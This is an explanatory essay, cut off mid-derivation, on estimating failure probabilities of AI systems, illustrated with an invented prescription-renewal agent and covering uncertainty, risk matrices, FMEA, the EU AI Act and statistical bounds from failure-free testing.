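# Estimating the Probability of Failure in Complex AI Systems

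## What a failure probability is and what makes it uncertain

A failure probability is the chance that a system violates one of its requirements in a stated amount of use. Engineers have used such numbers for decades. Designers of nuclear power plants developed one of the first detailed quantitative risk analyses (Paté-Cornell, *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, 2025), and US aviation has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). People who deploy AI systems, or decide whether others may deploy them, now need failure probabilities too, but these are harder to estimate. A reactor's shutdown software does one narrow job under conditions its makers can specify. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions such as looking up a record or sending an order, receives requests in any wording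 and may handle the same request differently from one time to the next. Estimates of its failure probability are often so uncertain that a single figure is misleading.

### Failure, harm and risk

The prescription agent is an invented system that handles one million prescription-renewal requests a year for a group of clinics. When a patient requests a renewal, the agent reads the patient's record, checks the request against the clinic's rules, and then approves the request, refuses it or passes it to a doctor.

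Utah is testing an AI service from the start-up Doctronic that renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, as Semafor reported in *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

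A failure is an output or action of the system that violates a stated requirement. A failure mode is one way of failing, and the prescription agent has three: it sends the patient an unclear message, it delays a renewal, or it approves a dangerous renewal (say, of a medicine that reacts badly with one that a hospital started last week). A failure doesn't have to cause harm. Approving the dangerous renewal is a failure whether the patient dies or a pharmacist notices the interaction in time.

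Severity is how much harm a failure does if it occurs. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures can occur, which for the prescription agent is a million requests a year. Disaster researchers instead use "exposure" to mean the people and property in harm's way, as Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati explain in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, which is also roughly how the EU AI Act defines it. How to combine them is less obvious than it looks. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does happen. An answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario s, its likelihood p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of such triplets:

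R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They thought the popular shorthand "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Suppose a clinic scores an unclear message at 1 point of harm and a dangerous renewal at 10,000. A year with 10,000 unclear messages then scores the same as a year with one dangerous renewal, though hardly anyone running a clinic would treat them as the same problem. The product does give the average loss, which is enough for a decision maker who cares only about averages but, as Paté-Cornell points out, too little for one who gives the extremes more weight.

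Rabanser and colleagues still use the shorthand, scoring the safety of AI agents by the chance of a rule violation times its expected severity. They credit that product to Kaplan and Garrick, who argued against it. Rabanser's group does leave the safety score out of its overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

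### What the number has to specify

The claim that "the agent fails 0.1% of the time" can't be checked until we specify which event counts as a failure, what the unit of use is, what the system includes and how it is used.

The definition of the event matters because a single figure for all three of the prescription agent's failure modes would mostly reflect unclear messages, so each mode needs its own probability. The assessor also needs a procedure for deciding whether the event happened, which software testers call an oracle. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, stresses that a failure is separate from the judgement about it. For example, a reviewer can overlook a drug interaction, which lowers the recorded failure rate without making the agent safer.

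The units of a failure probability are easy to mix up. If a chatbot needs several replies to resolve a billing dispute, the chance of failure per reply differs from the chance per dispute. For systems that run continuously, a rate per hour fits better. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list miles, task-hours and tool calls (single uses of an outside program by an agent) as possible measures of exposure, and complain that incident reports rarely record any of them. A count of failures can't be converted into a rate without such a measure.

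The choice of system boundary can change the failure probability by orders of magnitude. Pan and colleagues treat a deployed AI system as the model together with its data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. If the model inside the prescription agent proposes a dangerous renewal once in 10,000 requests, and an automatic interaction checker stops 99 of every 100 such proposals, then the failure probability is one in 10,000 for the model alone and one in a million for the model with its checker. Both figures are correct, but a vendor and a regulator will misunderstand each other if they are using different boundaries.

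Last comes the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. In the simplest case, where the software treats a given input x the same way every time, the failure probability is

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where P(x) is the share of requests that have the form x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. For an AI model that responds with some randomness, F(x) becomes a chance between 0 and 1. The software supplies F and the users supply P, so two groups of users can meet different failure probabilities from the same program. Suppose that the prescription agent delays 5% of the renewals where the patient's record is incomplete and 0.1% of the others. In a clinic where 2% of records are incomplete, it delays about 2 renewals in 1,000. In one where 20% are incomplete, it delays about 11.

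Measured scores also depend on the mix of questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The model is therefore far more reliable for a user who mostly asks the first kind of question than for one who mostly asks the second. The paper defines a language model's reliability as its probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, given the operational profile from which those tasks come. The experiment used illustrative profiles, so it shows how much the mix can matter but not what any real user's mix is.

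The profile is also why counting defects is a poor substitute for estimating failures. Zhao describes a classic study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

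Doctronic told Utah regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The remaining 0.8% are disagreements with a doctor, which may be harmless or may be the doctor's mistake, so they can't be converted into 8,000 failures per million renewals. People in urgent care also have different complaints from people renewing a long-standing prescription. And because Doctronic's Utah service passes uncertain cases to physicians, any claim about the service as a whole has to include those physicians. The rate of dangerous renewals could well be far below 0.8%, since the pilot covers only 190 common medicines and excludes pain and ADHD drugs, but the 99.2% figure is little or no evidence about that rate.

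### From one request to a million

Once p has a defined meaning, a short calculation turns it into the chance of trouble over a year. If the agent fails on one request with probability p, it gets through that request without failure with probability 1 − p. If requests are independent of each other and all have the same p, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Hence

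P(at least one failure in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), and

P(at least one failure in n uses) ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The product np is the expected number of failures. Suppose the prescription agent approves a dangerous renewal once in a million requests on average. It handles a million requests a year, so np equals 1 and the yearly chance of at least one dangerous renewal is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The risk to a single patient is nearly negligible, but the clinic group should expect such an event in most years. About 37% of years would pass without a dangerous renewal, another 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. The yearly chance of at least one would fall to about 10% if the failure rate were one in ten million, and rise above 99.99% if it were one in 100,000.

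The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is not always true in AI systems. If a faulty update to the drug database made dangerous renewals arrive in runs of ten, with the same long-run average of one a year, the chance of having any in a given year would fall to about 10%, but a year that had any would have at least ten. A clinic would want to prepare differently for these runs than for independent failures.

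### Chance and ignorance

All of this took p as known, but it rarely is. Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Each face of a well-balanced die has a probability of 1/6, so only the result of the next throw is uncertain. This uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance and remains even when the probability is known. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities of the faces are uncertain too. That added uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and better evidence could reduce it.

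Software failures involve both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. A conventional program with a design fault fails every time it receives the triggering input in the same state, so there is no chance in the program itself. An assessor is still uncertain, Zhao writes, because nobody knows all the inputs that trigger failures (epistemic) or which inputs will arrive next (aleatory). Language models add another source of chance because they usually pick their words partly at random.

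The distinction between the two kinds is less fixed than the die example suggests. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. An outside assessor would treat tomorrow's mix of patients as chance, but someone with the appointment book could partly predict it. Even a model of pure chance contains epistemic uncertainty. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li gives the example of wind on a building, which is random but whose statistics engineers estimate from a limited record.

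The two kinds of uncertainty are worth separating, even though both end up as probabilities, because a rate known exactly and a rate that is guessed support different statements even when the average is the same. Suppose long records have established that the prescription agent approves one dangerous renewal per million requests. The clinics can then say that there is a 63% chance of at least one next year.

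Now suppose there are no records. The assessor believes there is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw that would make it approve a dangerous renewal once in 10,000 requests, and that without the flaw it never does so. The average probability per request is again one in a million (0.01 × 0.0001). But the chance of at least one dangerous renewal next year is now about 1%, and if the flaw exists there will be around a hundred of them. Putting the average into the formula would overstate the chance of at least one as 63% and miss the possibility of around a hundred.

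Wider use of an agent evens out luck, but not uncertainty about whether the agent has a flaw. If ten clinic groups each ran an agent with a known failure rate, luck would vary from group to group and largely even out across them. A suspected flaw would be present in all ten groups or in none, so adding groups would not average it out.

Kaplan and Garrick handle this by giving the two ideas different names. A *frequency* is what one would measure by running the system a great many times, and a *probability* is a degree of confidence, which can itself be about a frequency. The honest report on a guessed rate is then a probability curve over possible frequencies, or one point on that curve, in the form "we are 90% confident that the frequency is no higher than this". Such a point is an upper bound: a value that, at a stated confidence, the failure probability does not exceed. (Where the evidence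 will not support even a curve, analysts can give a lower and an upper figure, in one theory called Belief and Plausibility.)

An experiment by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, shows how wide the range can be in practice. They had three AI models read hazard statements from the European Chemicals Agency's pages, and the best of them, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 runs. Its estimated failure probability still ranged from 0.0005 to 0.036 per substance, depending on what one assumed before the test, so the estimated chance of handling ten substances without a failure ranged from 69% to 99.5%. Even that range is probably too narrow, as the researchers acknowledge, because the 90 runs were ten repeats on each of only nine substances.

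### What makes a system complex

For estimating failure, an AI system is complex if it has many interacting parts, its inputs are open-ended and its behaviour changes with context. The prescription agent meets all of these conditions.

In a system with many parts, small failure rates add up. If a request takes twenty tool calls and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of spoiling it, the request fails about 2% of the time. Interactions make even that sum unreliable, because parts that each work as designed can still fail in combination. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed on its own. Open-ended inputs leave the operational profile partly unknown, and Zanotti and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability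 on some misuses of general-purpose systems before large-scale release. Sensitivity to context also makes test results a weaker guide to the next use. Rabanser and colleagues count it as a reliability problem when an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" struggles with "end my plan", and Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Testing the prescription agent with one phrasing of each request therefore gives an assessor little information about how it will handle patients who phrase their requests differently.

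## Ranking failures by the severity of their harm

An assessor with a limited budget can't estimate every failure probability equally well. A failure that happens once in a hundred requests will turn up in almost any test, so its rate takes little testing to estimate. A rare failure may never turn up, but that hardly matters if it is mild. Failures that are both severe and too rare to count easily need the most work, so the assessor should sort failures by severity before estimating how often they happen.

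### Expected harm

The usual way to rank failures is by expected harm, the average loss over a stated amount of use. For n uses and failure modes i with probability pᵢ per use and severity sᵢ,

expected harm = n × Σ pᵢ · sᵢ

Suppose the clinics that run the prescription agent score an unclear message at 1 point of harm, a delayed renewal at 20 and a dangerous renewal at 100,000. The last score averages over all dangerous renewals, including those a pharmacist catches in time. The agent receives a million requests a year.

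| Failure | Rate per request | Failures a year | Harm of each | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear message | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Delayed renewal | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Dangerous renewal, low estimate | 10^−8 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous renewal, high estimate | 3 × 10^−4 | 300 | 100,000 | 30,000,000 |

Tests can measure the rates in the first two rows reasonably well. In 10,000 test requests, an assessor would see about 100 unclear messages and 10 delays, enough to estimate the first rate to within about 20% and the second to within a factor of two. For dangerous renewals, 10^−8 is an optimistic guess. If none occurred in 10,000 tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 × 10^−4 at 95% confidence.

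The expected harm from dangerous renewals differs by a factor of 30,000 between those two rates. They rank last of the three failures at the low rate, but at the high rate they do a thousand times as much harm as the other two together. Their expected harm equals that of unclear messages at a rate of 10^−7 and that of delays at 2 × 10^−7, and 10,000 tests without a dangerous renewal can't establish whether the agent's rate is above or below those values. The ranking therefore depends on the failure with the least data. Changing the severity score doesn't help much either. If a dangerous renewal scored 10,000 points instead of 100,000, its expected harm would range from 100 to 3 million points, and the order would still be uncertain.

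The clinics can, however, decide what rate they would accept. If they tolerate an average of at most one dangerous renewal in ten years, and receive ten million requests in that time, the target is 10^−7 per request. This is a policy choice, and other clinics might choose differently. At the target rate, the expected harm of dangerous renewals is 10,000 points a year, which happens to equal that of unclear messages. Because the target is an average, an agent that exactly met it would still have a 26% chance of two or more dangerous renewals in a decade. The upper bound from the 10,000 tests is 3,000 times the target.

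### When a few events carry most of the harm

Expected harm is also easy to get wrong when the assessor calculates it from past losses. Some kinds of loss are heavy-tailed: the chance of a loss falls so slowly with its size that a few enormous ones make up most of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution,

P(loss > x) = x^(−a), for x ≥ 1

If a is 1.1, the chance of exceeding a given size falls only about thirteenfold when that size grows tenfold. Half of all losses are then below 1.9, yet the average loss is 11, and the largest 1% of losses account for about two-thirds of the total. The average of a hundred recorded losses will usually be well below 11, because the record usually lacks the very large losses that raise the true average. If a is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the recorded average tends to keep rising as more losses are added.

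An AI system can cause very large losses even when each failure does limited harm, because one flaw can affect thousands of requests. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update to the drug database makes the prescription agent approve 1,000 dangerous renewals before anyone notices. That event would do 100 million points of harm, so it adds a million points a year to the expected harm, compared with 30,000 from unclear messages and delays. There is a 90% chance that a ten-year record won't include it. The clinics would then estimate their expected harm at 30,000 points a year, when the true figure is 1.03 million, about 34 times as high. If the event happened once in those ten years, they would estimate about 10 million, nearly ten times the true figure.

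PRA for AI, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems, argues that empirical evidence sets only a lower bound on the dangers an AI model can pose. It recommends that assessors rely more on analytical models, theory and expert testimony, but acknowledges that the resulting probabilities are partly subjective and may differ between assessors.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the arithmetic and use a risk matrix. This is a grid with bands of frequency along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a colour that stands for a priority, typically green, yellow or red. Staff place each hazard in a cell and deal with the red ones first. The World Health Organization and the UK's National Health Service have both adopted the method, according to Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*

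*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They assign the same rating to many pairs in which one risk is far larger than the other, and they rank other pairs in the wrong order.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox in which two fuel leaks are rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but an ounce counts as a negligible loss and ten pounds as a marginal or critical one, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Yet the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week,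 more than five times as much as the second.

Better choices of colour can't remove the problem, as the blog Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. If risk is probability times severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a curve along which probability falls as severity rises. The cells have horizontal and vertical borders, so these curves cut across cells and no colouring can follow them exactly.

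Cox therefore set three weaker conditions: every hazard in a red cell must be worse than every hazard in a green one, slight increases in both probability and severity must not move a hazard directly from green to red, and equal risks must share a colour at the two extremes. Only one three-colour matrix of three rows and three columns meets these conditions. Its left column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red and the rest is yellow. With probability on the vertical axis, the bottom row holds the least likely events, so even this logically consistent matrix gives the lowest priority to any failure in the lowest probability band, whatever its severity. On a scale that divides probability per request into thirds, dangerous renewals would be green at both 10^−8 and 3 × 10^−4.

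Risk matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are frequent. Vatanpour and colleagues expect that pattern in many if not most uses of a matrix, because risk management has already made serious events less frequent. In Cox's example, each hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. If the constant is 0.75, a hazard of severity 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of 0.09, while a hazard of severity 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14. If both scales change from low to high at 0.5, the matrix rates the first hazard as medium, because its severity is high, and the second as low. The matrix gets every comparison between a medium and a low hazard backwards in this example, which is worse than ranking them at random.

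Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether a risk matrix would give a smaller risk a higher rating when applied to real hazards, using Canadian data on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusion. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The ratings nevertheless agreed with the calculated risks, although the "low" band covered a thousandfold range. To get a reversal, the researchers had to generate artificial hazards that fitted the trend in their data. One of these had a calculated risk of 0.21 and a medium rating, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 had a low rating. They concluded that Cox was right in theory but that the practical scope of the problem was limited in their data. The matrix's logarithmic bands probably helped, because they turn equal-risk curves into straight diagonals. The twelve infections also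 filled only the two lowest of the matrix's four priority levels, so the test provides little evidence about the hazards that an assessor would most want to rank correctly.

Defenders of the matrix mostly value the discussion people have while filling it in. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, lists robust discussion among its benefits and thinks it is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also argues that critics such as Cox analyse poorly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs people use in practice. Vatanpour's group would also keep the matrix as a way to start a conversation, as long as it doesn't determine the decision.

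That seems a fair defence of the meeting, but it doesn't justify the ranking. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed the oil industry's use of matrices and found no published study showing that they improve decisions, according to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. They also found that a small change in the limits of the bands could greatly change the order of the risks. They point out that a top band starting at $20 million gives the same score to a loss of $20 million and to one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo oil-well blowout. When harm is heavy-tailed, much of the total can fall in that one band. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, suggests that participants use the meeting to map out possible accidents and check that the critical controls are reliable, instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

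### Risk priority numbers

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is common in the aerospace, car and healthcare industries, goes into more detail. A team breaks a process into steps, lists how each step can fail and gives every failure mode three scores from 1 to 10: severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), where a high detection score means that people will probably miss the failure. The product is the risk priority number:

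RPN = S × O × D

The three scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A 10 is worse than a 2 but needn't be five times as bad. For the prescription agent, a team might give an unclear message 2 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 8 for detection, since nobody reads the messages before they go out, for an RPN of 112. A dangerous renewal might get 10, 2 and 4, because an automatic checker catches most of them, for an RPN of 80. The team would work on the wording of messages first. Yet if one dangerous renewal a year got past the checker, its expected harm would be 100,000 points, ten times that of the unclear messages. The severity scores made a dangerous renewal five times as bad as an unclear message, but the clinics had judged it 100,000 times as bad.

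In a similar example from the trade magazine Quality Digest, a manufacturing defect that could kill a customer (10 × 8 × 3) and one that would at worst be a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10) both score 240. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) shows that the thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, so ties between very different failures are common. Small disagreements about a score also change some RPNs more than others. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both have an RPN of 192, but adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

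The occurrence scale is too coarse for rare failures. Quality Digest reports that the older American car-industry manuals gave the lowest score, 1, to any rate of one in 1.5 million or lower. A prescription agent with a failure rate of one in 1.5 million would approve about two dangerous renewals every three years, while an agent that met the target of 10^−7 would approve one every ten years. Both would score 1, so the score can't show whether an agent meets the target.

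Krisper objects to the detection score because being detectable doesn't make a hazard less severe. That is true, but detecting a hazard in time does make harm less likely. The scale is again the more serious problem. An interaction checker that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous renewals cuts the risk a hundredfold, but lowering the detection score from 10 to 1, the largest improvement possible, cuts the RPN only tenfold.

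The car industry has since replaced the RPN with a rating called action priority, in a handbook that the American and German industry associations issued jointly in 2019 (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). The industry's older manuals already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, which suggests that engineers didn't trust the RPN for the worst failures. Action priority gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Human inspection can't earn a detection score better than 6, so a doctor who glances over the prescription agent's approvals would count as a weak safeguard. A failure that could kill gets a low priority if its occurrence score is 1, but the new handbook reserves that score for failures that are physically impossible, as when a part fits only one way round. A language model alone could hardly meet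 that standard, though fixed software around it might, by blocking listed combinations of drugs.

RPNs are still used in healthcare. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* multiplies the three scores in spreadsheets that people without technical training can audit, and argues that the product allows an objective comparison across risks. The scores are still judgements, even though anyone can check the multiplication. FMEA is easier to justify as a way to understand a process. When two hospital teams used it on the prescribing, giving and monitoring of two antibiotics, Shebl and colleagues found that the main steps on the teams' maps matched what a researcher saw on the wards.

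### Severity first, and the EU AI Act

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, but does not specify how to combine the two. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that the Act's July 2026 amendments left this definition unchanged.

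*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) sets out several readings of "combination". One is expected harm, which the paper criticises because an extremely severe harm can count as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. Another is a balancing analysis, which also weighs the benefits of a system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. Under a third, called severity-first, the regulator judges severity first, sets aside everything below a threshold, and spends money on estimating probability only for the rest.

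The order of the steps changes which failures the clinics study. If they started with severity and set a threshold of 1,000 points, they would carefully estimate the rate of dangerous renewals only. If they started with probability and dropped every failure they believed to be rarer than one in 10,000, they would study unclear messages and delays instead. They would drop dangerous renewals, based on a hopeful guess that the rate is 10^−8, before considering the harm to patients.

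Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implies a severity-first approach, combined with balancing. Their main evidence is Article 5, which bans some uses of AI outright. For example, it bans police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with some exceptions, regardless of how probable harm is in a given case. Annex III lists high-risk uses, all with potentially severe effects, and Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from that classification if it poses no significant risk, so probability is considered after severity.

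This is an interpretation, and parts of the Act fit it less well. Two of the bans in Article 5 require a judgement of how likely harm is, which Gasiola's group reads as a second step. The legislators could also have chosen the Annex III uses because they expected harm there to be both severe and fairly common. The argument is about how regulators sort whole systems, so using it to sort the failure modes of one system is an extension. The same reasoning still applies, though, because estimating probability takes a lot of work and it makes sense to do that work where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

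In the same paper, Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever measurement method gives its system the lowest risk. A company that estimates probability purely from the failures it has observed benefits from collecting little data. A developer who tries the prescription agent on 200 requests and sees no dangerous renewal can report a probability of 0, and hence a risk of 0. A company can also report a lower risk by choosing which event to measure, since a failure that is very unlikely in one interaction may be likely over a year of interactions. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

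Severity-first ranking makes the first trick harder, because testing less doesn't make a dangerous renewal less severe. But companies can also understate severity. The 100,000 points for a dangerous renewal depend on how often pharmacists step in, so a vendor could greatly lower the score, without any data, by assuming that pharmacists catch nearly all such renewals. The assessor should ask for evidence for that assumption, just as for a failure rate.

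### The case against ranking by severity

The main objection is that speculative catastrophes can draw attention away from frequent, documented harms. A terrible failure is easy to imagine, and without evidence its probability remains very uncertain, so it can stay at the top of the list indefinitely. If the true rate of dangerous renewals is 10^−8, a clinic group that spends its whole safety budget on them is addressing 1,000 points of expected harm a year while neglecting 30,000 points from delays and unclear messages.

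There is some evidence that people do misjudge in this direction. Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital teams' lists with three years of incident reports. Every matching incident had a rating of no harm or minor harm, but the teams had mostly scored the same failures between 5 and 7 out of 10 for severity. The researchers suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst. Both teams also left omitted doses off their lists, although staff reported that failure most often. The comparison rests on only 22 incidents, and staff may not report everything. Still, ranking by severity can't correct for a common failure that is missing from the list. Mild harms can also add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly and may together do serious damage.

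Severity should decide which probabilities to estimate carefully, but it needn't decide which failures to fix first. The clinics already know the rate of delays well enough to act on it. They can reduce delays this month, based on the expected harm, while the assessor spends the testing budget on dangerous renewals. To catch harms that add up, the assessor can score a year's worth of each failure as well as a single case, and check the list against complaints and incident reports. A catastrophe should go on the list only if the assessor can describe how the system's action would lead to the harm. This is easy for a dangerous renewal: the agent misses a drug that the hospital started, the checker lacks the hospital's record, the pharmacist doesn't notice, and the patient takes both drugs.

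This answers the objection for failures like the dangerous renewal, whose path is concrete and whose estimate more evidence could narrow. It is less convincing for catastrophes whose path nobody can describe in steps, or whose estimated probability no affordable test would change. Money spent on estimating those competes with money for fixing delays, since the same clinics pay for both. An assessor can reasonably stop working on such an estimate once further work would not change what the clinics do, while still reporting that the probability is unknown.

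## What failure-free testing can show

After 10,000 tests with no dangerous renewals, the prescription agent could still be approving up to 300 a year. The short calculation behind this bound is useful for common failures, but rare ones require an enormous number of tests. The calculation is valid only if the tests are a random sample of real requests, are independent of one another, and have a grader (the person or program that judges each result) who catches every failure. Tests that do not match real use are a separate problem, but even AI tests that do match are often not independent, and their graders often miss failures.

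### The rule of three

If the agent fails with probability p per request, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 × 10^−4.

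The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below 3 × 10^−4. The bound also isn't an estimate of the rate, since an agent that never fails would get the same figure. In medicine, guidance recommends the rule for assigning frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article for drug-safety staff, describes how this can make such an effect look more common than it is.

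The 3 in the rule of three becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula instead because it lets researchers choose the confidence level. Many statistical packages report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end, so with no failures its upper end is 3.7/n rather than 3/n. Two teams can therefore report different "95%" bounds from the same failure-free test.

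The same method works when some tests fail. After k failures, the exact binomial bound (also called the Clopper-Pearson bound) is the p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. For one failure, the equation is

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

which gives np ≈ 4.7.

| Dangerous renewals in 10,000 tests | 95% upper bound | Possible dangerous renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
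| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |

The bounds are valid only if the assessor fixes the number of tests in advance and reports every run. An agent with a true failure rate of 3 × 10^−4 has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests in a run, so a developer who did 14 runs, each with fresh requests, would have about an even chance of getting at least one failure-free run to publish.

To show that the agent meets the clinics' target of 10^−7, an assessor needs about 30 million tests without a failure, as many requests as the clinics receive in 30 years. An agent that meets the target may still not pass. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 10^−7 would fail three times on average in 30 million tests, and would have only a 5% chance of no failures. Even an agent ten times safer than the target would have a 26% chance of failing at least once. The assessor could allow one failure, but would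 then need 47 million tests.

A test of 10,000 requests provides almost no evidence about whether the agent meets the target. An agent at the target rate would pass 99.9% of the time, and an agent ten times worse would pass 99% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to public safety benchmarks, eight of which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of harmful requests would almost always do so at least once on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 such requests. A model with a rate of one in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 would get it 95% of the time. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, argues that critics who dismiss these benchmarks go too far, because a clean result is strong evidence against common harms. It can't rule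 out rare ones, because zero harmful responses in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses.

Many evaluators of language models use a different calculation, which doesn't work when there are no failures. They draw error bars whose width is proportional to √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed failure rate. If f is 0, the error bars have no width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They prefer an approximation called the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval, because they consider the exact binomial interval wider than it needs to be. For a safety claim,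 though, a bound that is slightly too high is better than one that is slightly too low. After a test with no failures, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, a little lower than the exact bound.

### Starting from ignorance

The Bayesian version starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about p before the test. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, Bayes's rule turns it into a distribution with density

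(n + 1)(1 − p)^n

and 95% of that distribution lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). For 10,000 tests this is practically the same bound as before, but now the assessor can say that there is a 95% probability that the agent's rate is below 3 × 10^−4.

That statement depends on the prior, and a uniform prior is a strange way to express ignorance. It gives even odds that the agent fails on more than half of all requests, and a one-in-ten-million chance that it meets the target. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the agent meets the target is still only 0.1%. Suppose another assessor spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^−8 to 10^−2. That assessor starts with a 17% probability that the agent meets the target, and the same test raises it to 27%. Both could claim to have started from ignorance. (Conservative Bayesian inference limits this dependence by using the least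 favourable prior that fits what the assessor can defend.)

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used a similar prior to show how little a clean record proves about the future. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. If the assessor initially treats all values of λ as equally likely, the distribution after the test has density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving t more hours is e^(−λt) for any given λ, and averaging over λ gives

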